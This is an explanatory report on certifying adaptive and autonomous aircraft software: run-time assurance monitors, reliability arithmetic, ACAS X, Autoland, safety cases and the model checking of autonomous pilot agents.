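Wilkinson and colleagues developed the list with one example controller in mind. It is more useful than a general demand for safety because an engineer can turn most entries into numerical requirements and test the result under DO-178C. They treat the objectives as the starting point for those requirements and say that software assurance alone cannot make adaptive systems safe.

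### An industry standard for run-time assurance

The standards body ASTM International turned the architecture into a standard, F3269. The 2017 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, applied to unmanned aircraft. The title of the 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, refers to aircraft systems in general. This version offers run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the kind that DO-178C provides.

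*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains a draft of the standard's second edition. Four trusted parts surround the untrusted complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor compares behaviour with the limits, a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, and a switch determines which commands take effect. All four must have the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed, which is Level A if its failure could be catastrophic. The approach therefore saves effort only where monitoring and recovery are much simpler than the task.

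The standard also limits the complex function to conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose a new autopilot could fly at 40 to 150 knots, the monitor works at 50 to 150, and the recovery function works at 60 to 140. The autopilot may then fly only at 60 to 140 knots until someone builds a better monitor or recovery function. The standard leaves the applicant to calculate the safety margins.

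One stated goal is to let manufacturers change the complex function after approval with little recertification, since the safety argument does not depend on that function. Change impact analysis would then no longer be an obstacle for adaptive software. But the examples that Nagarajan and colleagues describe rely on fallbacks that would not be adequate for an airliner without a pilot. In the first, a pilot on board can disconnect a learning autopilot. In the second, a safety pilot takes over an experimental aircraft when its adaptive controller misbehaves. The third is a German cargo drone that ends its own flight before it can leave a permitted area over unpopulated ground.

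### How far short the numbers fall

Suppose a complex function leaves its limits once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent and every uncaught departure destroys the aircraft, the rate of loss is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This failure rate is 10,000 times lower than that of the complex function alone, but 100 times higher than the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. At 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies 90 million hours over its life would lose an expected nine aircraft to this function alone.

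To close the gap, the protection would have to fail only once in a million demands, or the complex function would have to leave its limits only once in 100,000 hours. About 30,000 consecutive successes in realistic tests would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 95 per cent confidence, while a claim of one in a million would need about 3 million successes. An applicant could also argue that only one uncaught departure in a hundred would destroy the aircraft, which would bring the result to 10⁻⁹, but this would also need evidence.

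Multiplying the two figures is itself doubtful, because some situations are hard for any design. If 1 per cent of demands are hard, and two different programs each fail on a tenth of these and on nothing else, each program fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplication then predicts a joint failure once in a million demands. But even if the programs' failures on the hard demands are unrelated, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or once in 10,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, treat it as well established that multiplying the two probabilities does not give a valid answer.

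Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to rescue the multiplication. It began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults at all. Instead of asking how often such a backup fails, they ask how likely it is to contain any fault that matters. A perfect monitor never misses a departure. For an imperfect one they make the worst assumption, that it misses all of them. Whether the monitor contains a fault was settled when its engineers built it, and does not depend on which situation arises today. The rate of uncaught failures is therefore at most

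F × P

where F is the failure rate of the complex function and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If P is 10⁻⁴, the answer is again 10⁻⁷ per hour, this time without assuming that the two fail independently. The difficulty is in justifying P. Formal proof and simplicity can make perfection plausible, but the final figure is an assessor's judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby use 10⁻³ as their example of a fairly modest claim. With that value the result is 10⁻⁶.

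Shared causes of failure need a separate term, because a monitor that reads the same sensors as the complex function can be wrong at the same time. The standard example is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp recount that its active navigation unit shut down after a numerical overflow, and that the identical backup had already shut down for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby add a rate M for shared causes, giving M + F × P. Proving more about the monitor reduces only P.

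A monitor's false alarms can also be dangerous. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset the system, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor had done exactly what its designers specified, so a proof of its code would not have revealed the problem. Designers can reduce false alarms by making a monitor harder to trigger, but it may then miss a real problem. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that this is why the A340's warning computer ignored the low-fuel signal.

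Finally, a monitor can only turn a wrong action into no action, and something else must then make the aircraft safe. A reactor can shut down and a car can often stop at the roadside, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. The figures below are invented, but none is extreme:

| Source of catastrophic failure | Assumption | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Protection fails independently | 1 in 10,000 departures | 10⁻⁷ |
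| Shared cause | 1 departure in 1,000 comes from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor | 10⁻⁶ |
| False alarms | One every 100 hours, and the fallback fails once in 20,000 uses | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No safe fallback state | 1 departure in 100 happens where the fallback cannot save the aircraft | 10⁻⁵ |

Together they come to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one loss in 86,000 hours. Most of that comes from the last row, which improving the monitor would not change. A stronger case for run-time assurance therefore starts with the fallback, especially with keeping the aircraft where one exists.

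### Collision avoidance from a table

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the FAA, shows how much engineers can decide beforehand. The airliner version tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS II, does this with hand-written rules. For ACAS X, engineers specified what to avoid and had a computer work out the advice.

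They described an encounter by a few variables, including the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are closest and the advice already in force. They gave a cost to a collision, and much smaller costs to alerting the pilots and to changing the advice. The computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach, using the rule

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

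Q is the expected total cost of giving advice a in state s. C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the minimum assumes that the system gives the best available advice a′ from then on. The Q values are stored in a table. In flight, the software estimates the current state from its sensors, looks up the Q values for that state and gives the advice with the lowest expected cost.

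The system trades off safety against nuisance alerts by choosing the option with the lower expected penalty. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. If an alert would cut the chance of collision from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.005 without the alert and 0.011 with it, so the system stays silent. If an alert would cut the chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.05 without the alert and 0.02 with it, so the system alerts the pilots.

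The table suits DO-178C much better than a neural network does, even though nobody could write a separate requirement for every entry. Each number has a definition, and a second team can recalculate it from the same model and costs. The table also stays the same in service. The open questions are whether the model resembles real encounters and whether the costs are right. During development, formal analysis found situations in which the system's advice conflicted with a safety proof, and the designers could examine them before anyone relied on the table.

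RTCA published a standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018 and one for the version for larger uncrewed aircraft in 2020. The public evidence consists mostly of simulated encounters and flight tests, and the record in service is still short. On most airliners the pilots carry out the system's advice themselves, so they make the final decision.

### Systems that take over in an emergency

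The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) compares a fighter's path with a stored terrain map and continually works out whether a recovery is still possible. At the last moment it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The system decides only when to act, because engineers fixed the manoeuvre, the terrain data and the safety margin before it entered service.

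In this system, the human pilot fills the role of Simplex's complex function and, like that function, cannot be verified. Nagarajan and colleagues list the system among the examples in F3269. The system's designers ranked their requirements strictly: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. The system waits until the last moment to act, which keeps false alarms rare because a pilot who is still flying deliberately will nearly always have turned away by then.

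Auto GCAS has flown on F-16s since 2014, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, many of whom had lost consciousness or become disoriented. This is the best operational evidence for any of these systems. However, the military approved it for an aircraft that has an ejection seat and no passengers.

Garmin's Autoland, which has civil approval, lands a small aircraft after the pilot becomes incapacitated. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself. Ryan (2026) reports in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that it selects an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands. The program decides which airport to use, but it weighs factors such as runway length, weather and fuel by rules that engineers wrote and tested before approval.

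The FAA first certified Garmin Autoland in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it was available on more than 15 models, with business jets added that year. Daleo found only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which ended in a safe landing. One success is weak statistical evidence, since a system that failed 95 per cent of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of it. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come from its development and test landings.

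Approval is also easier because emergencies are rare. If a pilot became incapacitated once in a million flight hours and Autoland failed in one landing out of a hundred, there would be one accident in 100 million hours. Without Autoland, almost every such emergency would end in a crash. An aircraft with no pilot needs its landing system on every flight, so a failure rate of one in a hundred would be unacceptable. The record of emergency systems is therefore weak evidence that similar software could replace the pilot.

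### Replacing the pilot under the ordinary rules

Two American companies want to do that, and both present their aircraft as automated. Reliable Robotics is fitting its system to the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo and passenger aircraft. In 2023 it said that the FAA had accepted its certification plan without special conditions or exemptions. Wisk, owned by Boeing, is developing a four-seat electric air taxi that people on the ground would supervise. Wisk describes the software as procedural and its results as deterministic.

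Describing the software as deterministic is good strategy. If programmers have fixed its behaviour and nothing learns in service, the companies can trace requirements and measure coverage in the usual way, and the FAA can work towards an ordinary type certificate, its approval of an aircraft's design. But determinism means only that the software gives the same output for the same inputs. Someone still has to write requirements for everything a pilot on board would have noticed and handled without instructions. A supervisor on the ground can do some of this work while the radio link is working.

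Neither company has finished. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) describes demonstrations in October 2026 in which a Caravan taxied, took off and landed by itself at Albuquerque. A safety pilot was on board, and a second pilot supervised from more than 700 miles away. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026), Reliable Robotics' first FAA approval is 18 to 24 months away. The product covered by that approval would keep a pilot in the cockpit, and the chief executive expects flights without one to take at least three years. Wisk has no type certificate either. According to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), no eVTOL air taxi, with or without a pilot, earned one from the FAA that year.

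### Checking whether the certificate still applies

All these limits rest on conditions that held at the time of approval, but an aircraft may fly for decades, during which its sensors wear and its surroundings change. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that an autonomous system should check for itself whether it is still within the bounds of its certification. They call this self-certification, although the system cannot grant, extend or renew its own approval.

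In this design, the system can consult two models. A safety model lists the assumptions and limits from the original certification, and a self model describes the system's own parts and how each should behave. A rule-based agent, whose decisions engineers can verify formally, compares both models with what is happening. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent flags the sensor as faulty and can then stop using it, change the mission or alert the operator.

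A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to catch. The agent can recognise the problem only if the self model includes which readings are plausible, and on Flight 903 reasonable assumptions about plausible readings failed in an emergency. The safety model has a similar gap, since it contains only the assumptions someone thought to write down.

The self model also has to change as parts age, and Fisher and colleagues would update it using predictions of wear. This raises the problem of learned state again, because nobody will have verified the updated versions before approval. A cautious certifier could let updates narrow the permitted limits but never widen them. A worn actuator could then lower the aircraft's maximum permitted speed, but an engineer would still have to restore the original limit.

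## Safety cases in place of fixed objectives

DO-178C lists the evidence a developer must produce, but most of the reasoning that connects this evidence to a safe aircraft is unwritten. In a safety case, the developer writes that reasoning down. The developer claims that the system is acceptably safe for a specified use and environment, argues for the claim, and supports each step with evidence. An independent assessor then looks for weaknesses. Because the evidence isn't prescribed in advance, a developer of unusual software can offer whatever best supports the claim.

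The practice of writing safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard turned it into a general method, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. In York's Goal Structuring Notation, a case is a tree with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The arguments are mostly inductive, so good evidence makes the claim more likely but does not prove it.

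### The reasoning behind a list

In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby asks whether full MC/DC is evidence of good tests or of good requirements, since poor tests and poor requirements can both leave gaps in coverage. Developers of ordinary software can meet the objective without answering this question. A controller with learned weights needs a substitute for the objective, which is hard to find without knowing what the objective was meant to show.

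Rushby also argued that DO-178B, then the current edition, addresses correctness, not safety. Under it, developers show that the code matches its requirements, while other engineers decide whether those requirements are safe. For adaptive systems, he proposed that developers directly analyse whether the implementation preserves safety.

In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) saw adaptation as the extreme case of a wider trend he called delayed binding. Engineers were settling the final configuration of flight software later and later, for instance by loading settings just before use or letting the software reconfigure itself after a fault. Certifiers could no longer count on examining a finished program long before it entered service. Rushby accepted that standards work well in conservative fields, where committees can build in the lessons of earlier systems,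 but expected them to do worse where innovation outpaces that experience.

He wondered how much of aviation's good safety record was due to the standards. The A340's fuel computers had gone through a rigorous process and still failed badly. He suggested that the process may always have depended on cautious designers and a strong safety culture, which outsourcing and bought-in components were eroding. A couple of incidents cannot establish that, but if he was right, a newcomer without that culture could meet every objective and still build a dangerous system.

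### A safety case for a delivery drone

Suppose a drone carries blood samples between two hospitals and chooses its own route around the weather. Its route planner is too complex to verify, so a small program checks each route and rejects any that crosses ground the map marks as occupied. The developer's main claim is that, in daylight and in winds up to 10 metres per second, the drone will kill someone on the ground no more than once in 10 million flight hours. The figures are invented.

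| Sub-claim | Evidence | How an assessor might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the important hazards | Hazard workshops, accident records, trial flights | A rare hazard may be missing from all of them |
| The drone accepts only routes over ground marked as empty | Formal proof of the route checker | The proof may not hold for the compiled code |
| The drone stays close to its route | Flight tests in winds up to the limit | Gusts near tall buildings may be stronger than any in the tests |
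| It makes a forced landing at most once in 10,000 hours | Motor and battery records | The records may come from newer batteries |
| Ground marked as empty has people on it only 0.2 per cent of the time | Repeated surveys across the whole map | The drone does not fly over the whole map equally |

If half of all forced landings on occupied ground kill someone, the expected rate is

10⁻⁴ × 0.002 × 0.5 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

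which just meets the target. The weakest link is the survey. The planner has to avoid buildings and busy roads, so it favours parks and playing fields, and these fill up on a sunny weekend. If people are present under the chosen routes 4 per cent of the time, the rate becomes 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 20 times too high. The proof of the route checker is still valid, and no test of the software would reveal the problem.

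The developer could repeat the survey along the routes the planner picks, or narrow the claim to weekdays. A new survey would be unreliable if the planner kept learning, because its routes might change afterward.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a step in the argument, such as the planner's bias toward parks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers generic defeaters for reviewers to try, along with outline arguments about hazard analysis, safety monitors, machine-learning sensors and changes to a system over time.

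### York's outline for adaptive flight control

The US Air Force's European research office commissioned York to study the subject for NASA. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) reviews the rules for clearing flight-control software, assesses the state of safety cases for adaptive systems, and outlines a general approach.

They found that traditional clearance relies heavily on evidence about the development process and in effect requires engineers to determine the system's behaviour beforehand. They mainly reviewed UK defence standards, which leave room for non-standard arguments, and put off a detailed comparison with DO-178B and US military standards.

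They found few results on the safety of adaptive systems and no substantive work on certifying agents for flight. Work on neural networks was the furthest advanced. Kurd and Kelly had earlier reported, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, that there were no analytical methods for certifying such networks, which typically confined them to advisory roles. Kurd and Kelly then designed a restricted network, described in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), whose behaviour engineers can express in meaningful terms. A safety argument can therefore refer to what the network does as well as how its developers trained it.

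Alexander and colleagues explained why process evidence is not enough. A developer could build the program that runs a neural network, or the interpreter for a rule-based agent, to Level A without anyone knowing what the network or the rules will make the aircraft do. They therefore wanted arguments about the product's behaviour, supported by process evidence. They expected little from formal verification, because engineers struggle to build models that match both the adaptive software and its environment.

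York's outline divides an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. Adaptation is useful mainly because it moves some situations, such as flight with a damaged wing, from unsafe to abnormal but safe. The main argument is that the aircraft gains this benefit without any increase in risk. One way to support this argument is to show that the adaptive system behaves like a conventional one wherever the conventional one is safe, and stays safe in some situations where the conventional one would not. Another is to apply the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, by showing that the remaining risk is tolerable, that only adaptation can provide the benefit, and that reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth.

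The condition of no added risk is very demanding. Suppose severe damage occurs once in 10 million flight hours and adaptation saves 60 per cent of the aircraft involved, preventing 6 × 10⁻⁸ losses per hour. If the adaptive software itself causes one loss in 17 million hours of ordinary flight, it cancels this benefit. Showing by testing alone that the software causes losses less often than this would take about 50 million hours without a loss.

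Below the main argument, the developer chooses among alternatives that depend on the design:

| Design question | One approach | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How will engineers validate the controller? | Compare it with conventional control laws, then simulate damage those laws cannot handle | Show that its handling is acceptable in its own right |
| What keeps it within safe limits? | The controller's own design | A separate monitor that can change its commands |
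| When does it adapt? | During development, to failures the engineers imagined | In flight, to whatever happens |
| How does it respond to damage? | It infers the change from its sensors and switches mode | It uses the same control throughout |

In the study, York preferred to limit the motion of the whole aircraft, because a limit on a single actuator could block the unusual movement that would save a damaged aircraft.

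Some of the evidence could come from training. One of the York researchers had seen a proposal for a neural-network fuel gauge in which developers would compare the network's estimates with the true fuel quantity during training and use statistics to calculate an upper bound on the error. Such a bound is easier to justify for a fuel gauge, which has a true answer to compare with, than for a controller after damage.

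Alexander and colleagues acknowledged that their arguments were tentative. Researchers usually derive reusable arguments from successful safety cases, but no such cases existed for adaptive flight control, so the team worked from first principles. They did not try to combine the arguments into a complete safety case, and they thought it highly improbable that all of them would last.

### Autonomous systems under UK military rules

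*An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, explains that the fourth issue of Defence Standard 00-56 (2007) required UK military projects to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment. The standard did not specify how the developer of an autonomous aircraft should organise this argument.

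In *Structuring Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2008) tried several ways to build a safety case. One was to argue that the system is equivalent to a human operator, and another was to work out which capabilities it needs from its level of autonomy. They also tried to reconstruct the reasons behind a US Department of Defense guide to unmanned systems, and in the process concluded that much of the published advice on autonomous systems was "of very low value or potentially dangerous". Having to write the justification for each item on a checklist quickly exposes the items that have no good one, which an engineer can otherwise follow for years without noticing the problem.

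Human equivalence is attractive because it avoids defining safety from scratch, but York's earlier study noted that it is hard to characterise what human pilots do. Some proposals to license autonomous pilots still compare the system with human pilots, and base the licence on a dependability case, which is closely related to a safety case.

The safety argument also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, 2009) discusses whether the operator belongs inside it, and whether operators follow a script or improvise. A developer who treats the drone's ground supervisor as part of the environment can easily assume that the supervisor will respond correctly. If the supervisor is part of the system, the developer has to justify that assumption like any other claim about the system.

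Defence Standard 00-56 had reached its eighth issue by October 2023. For certified aircraft using machine learning, the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, now asks the applicant to agree an approach for each project. It names York's more recent method for assuring machine learning among the guidance to consider (MAA, 2025).

### Persuasion, judgement and the meaning of "safe"

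The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so they may collect reasons to believe its claim and neglect reasons to doubt it. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed before the accident, had failed to deal with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The MAA's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, draws on the inquiry in a chapter on such pitfalls.

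Defenders reply that a safety case should be easy to challenge. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) judge a case by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws by checking single steps rather than testing the whole system. They favour precisely defined notations and automated tools, because a vague claim is hard to refute. These would help with the proof of the drone's route checker, but much less with the survey. The mistake there was in choosing which ground to count, and an assessor who knew the local parks might find it sooner than an expert in formal logic.

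In that example, one assessor might accept the survey and another reject it, and the developer could not know beforehand which assessor the project would get. A list of objectives is more predictable. The usual reply is that the list also leaves plenty to judgement, especially for adaptive software, as Jacklin found. With a written argument, the two assessors can at least see which step they disagree about. But the argument does not settle the disagreement, so a company planning a budget has good reason to prefer the list.

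The most serious objection is that a safety case still needs a specification of safe behaviour. This is manageable for the drone, because the specification only has to define the ground it must avoid, not the best route. York's comparison with a conventional controller provides a standard for normal flight, but there may be no such standard after severe damage. York suggested adapting DO-178B's descriptions of major and hazardous failures to define acceptable handling, but those descriptions are too general to provide the limit on unwanted roll that the F-15 team lacked. A safety case therefore has the same gap as DO-178C after severe damage, although an honest one makes the gap easier to see.

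### Three properties in place of 71 objectives

In 2016 the FAA started an effort to find a small set of properties that would be sufficient for approving any product that has them. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, published the resulting definitions for NASA. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the three properties, which raise familiar problems for an adaptive flight controller:

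| Property | What the applicant must show | Problem for adaptive flight control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want | Nobody has completely defined good behaviour after unforeseen damage |
| Correctness | The product performs those functions correctly in foreseeable conditions | Adaptation is most useful in conditions nobody foresaw |
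| Innocuity | Anything in the product beyond what those functions require has no unacceptable effect on safety | Engineers cannot easily separate the weights a function needs from the rest |

The properties free an applicant from particular methods such as MC/DC, but their first line still requires completeness. They therefore help most with software that engineers can specify but cannot easily trace or cover with tests.

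According to the white paper, the properties are too abstract to serve as a means of compliance by themselves but could be refined into a specific set for machine learning. *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists the claim that they are too abstract to be practical as one of five misconceptions. Much depends on the arguments people build to show that a system has the properties. Wasson and Holloway (2022) wrote a guide to these arguments, *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*. Shankar and colleagues tried to produce evidence that would fit both DO-178C's objectives and the three properties, using a module that detects failures on a small rotorcraft and recovers from them. The module was conventional software, so it did not test the harder cases.

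Supporters hoped the FAA would issue an advisory circular accepting the properties as a means of compliance. A decade after the effort began, the agency was still publishing research on them. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) applies them at the highest assurance level to an AI system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. A research report does not bind the FAA's certification staff, and without a circular, an applicant who wanted to use the properties would have to get them accepted for that project.

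### UL 4600 and claims that can expire

Developers of self-driving cars adopted safety cases faster. UL 4600, a voluntary standard from the American safety organisation UL, appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in March 2023. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists many topics the case must address, but does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark for road tests. The lists partly address the problem of forgotten hazards, because a developer has to explain why a topic does not apply. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) say that safety cases have become best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 appeared. They worked for Edge Case Research, a company that builds such cases, so their opinion is not neutral.

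York has extended this approach to autonomous systems generally. McDermid, Calinescu and Habli (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply but need additions. In July 2026, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues updated the university's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Like UL 4600, SACE is guidance that a developer may follow, and neither document gives an aircraft civil approval.

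UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking the case after release, using measurements that would reveal a false claim. The operator could use the drone's camera to count people beneath the route. If people appeared in 4 per cent of the pictures instead of 0.2 per cent, the operator would know the argument had failed, quite possibly before the first forced landing.

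## Proposals to license autonomous pilots like human pilots

A safety case for an aircraft without a pilot has to cover the decisions a pilot would otherwise make, but nobody has written a complete specification of them. Authorities license human pilots without such a specification, and since about 2010 researchers have proposed a similar approval process for software that replaces a pilot.

### The argument for a licence

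The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can find out whether a pilot is safe by examining the pilot's brain.
2. Authorities approve pilots on the competence they have demonstrated, and this works well enough.
3. An autonomous flight system does the pilot's job.
4. Authorities should therefore approve the system on demonstrated competence too.

Mark Roboff, who chaired an industry committee on AI in aviation, pointed out in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that examiners do not attach electrodes to a pilot's head during a check flight, and would not know how to interpret the readings if they did.

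Naval engineers clear an aircraft as safe on the condition that a qualified pilot flies it. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a thesis on naval aircraft, describes qualifying that pilot as "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer decides to trust the pilot to use good judgement when something goes wrong.

The third premise changes what a manufacturer has to prove. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), point out that the maker of a crewed aircraft can leave it to others to establish that the pilot is competent. If software takes the pilot's place, the maker must show that the software's decisions do not endanger anyone. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the same shift of responsibility,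 from the user of a system to its designers, developers and testers.

The argument for licensing autonomous pilots like human pilots also depends on an unstated premise, that a demonstration reveals as much about software as about a person. An examiner relies on a human candidate having common sense and other human qualities that the examination never tests, and software may lack them. Most of the dispute over licensing concerns this premise.

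Examiners ignore a human pilot's neurons because they cannot interpret them, which is no reason to ignore the inside of an autonomous system that engineers can interpret. Fisher and colleagues argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted, not just what it did. In their example, a car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored or because it is briefly avoiding a crash, and a roadside observer could not tell which. An examiner can ask a human driver for the reason, and an engineer can look it up in a rule-based agent.

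Most of the proposals use only one part of human licensing, such as the rule book or the practical test, and combine it with other evidence.

### Checking an agent against the rule book

Pilots must know and follow the Rules of the Air, which cover matters such as who gives way to whom. Webster, Fisher and colleagues reasoned that an agent replacing the pilot should follow the same rules when making decisions. This fit British policy at the time, which was that unmanned aircraft should behave equivalently to crewed ones.

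The British rules ran to about 15,000 words. The team chose three that engineers could state clearly and that might conflict:

| Rule | What the agent had to satisfy |
|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on, each turns right | Whenever it believes an object is approaching, it believes its direction is right |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | When it has to change heading there and nobody has told it otherwise, it does not believe its direction is right |
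| Do not taxi without permission | Whenever it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |

In temporal logic, the first requirement is

□(B approaching ⇒ B direction-right)

where □ means "at every moment from now on" and B means "the agent believes". A belief here is only an item of stored data. A model checker then tried every sequence of messages that the simulated sensor, navigation system and air traffic control could send, looking for one that would make the agent break a rule.

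The team began with a simple agent that reacted to each message in a fixed way, and the checker needed only milliseconds per rule. They then wrote a belief-desire-intention agent with 44 plans, for which checking a single rule took minutes or hours. Both agents satisfied all three rules. To test the method, the team put a typical programming mistake into the second agent, so that it no longer gave collision avoidance priority over navigation. The checker found the fault, which would make the agent start turning right to avoid an approaching aircraft near an aerodrome and then turn left to follow its route.

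A good pilot sometimes breaks the head-on rule. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is about to turn left, and a right turn would lead into its path. Webster and colleagues added plans that accounted for the other aircraft's apparent intention. The improved agent no longer obeyed the rule as written, so they replaced it with three cases, for an aircraft that seems about to turn right, one that seems about to turn left, and one whose intention is unknown, and the agent satisfied all three.

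The change was sensible, but the checker then compared the agent with the team's own version of the rule. A certifier would have to approve that version as well as the proof. Many other rules also depend on judgement, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) concludes that formalising the complete Rules of the Air would be impractical, partly because some passages have more than one reasonable interpretation.

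### From three rules to 23 properties

In 2014 the same group published *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, in which Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked 23 properties of an agent flying a simulated aircraft from one airport to another. Eight came from the Rules of the Air. The other 15 concerned airmanship, the good practice that people expect of a competent pilot but that the rules leave out. The team derived these 15 from interviews with experts. One of them was that the commander should check the fuel before starting to taxi.

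The number overstates the coverage. Three collision-avoidance rules shared one formula, which required the agent to enter its "emergency avoid" phase eventually after it learned of an intruder. Seven airmanship properties shared a single form. For example, the team translated "pay attention to fuel levels" as a requirement that the agent always eventually request another fuel reading. An agent that requested one every hour would satisfy that formula. Webster and colleagues suggest that checkers able to handle time limits could help with rules that require action "as soon as possible".

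The proofs also assumed that the rest of the aircraft worked. The agent only made the decision to avoid the intruder, while a separate planner calculated the turn and the flight control system carried it out. If the planner had calculated a turn in the wrong direction, the agent would still have passed.

Within those limits, the method found a fault in how the agent updated its fuel readings. The agent received a new reading at three points in its mission but deleted the old one at only two, so it could hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. Simulated flights had missed the fault because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. The checker found it in under six minutes and took about two hours to confirm that the corrected agent was free of it. An examiner on a check flight would probably have missed it too, unless the aircraft ran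 short of fuel.

The rule against flying within 500 feet of another aircraft specifies a distance, so the team took a different approach and modelled the positions of the aircraft and of one intruder flying straight towards it. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the separation never fell below 500 feet.

They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. They attributed the difference mainly to the modelled aircraft changing direction instantly. With a realistic rate of turn, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, and the property still held. The model still showed 109 feet more separation than the simulator, which is an error on the unsafe side. This did not matter in this encounter, but it could in one with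 a smaller safety margin.

Making the model more realistic can also reduce what a proof covers. In a simple model where the sensor reports only "intruder" or "no intruder", the checker can try both reports at every step. If the intruder in a more realistic model flies past at a safe distance, the sensor never reports it, and the checker never examines the agent's response. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models at different levels of detail.

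This work resembles a pilot's theory examination but is more thorough in one respect, because the checker covers every case in its model, while a candidate answers only a sample of questions. The checker runs the agent's own program and inspects its beliefs at each step, so the work does not depend on the premise about neurons. Webster and colleagues say that obeying the rules is not enough for certification, and they offer the results as one piece of evidence among several. The checker would also have to pass an assessment before an authority could rely on it.

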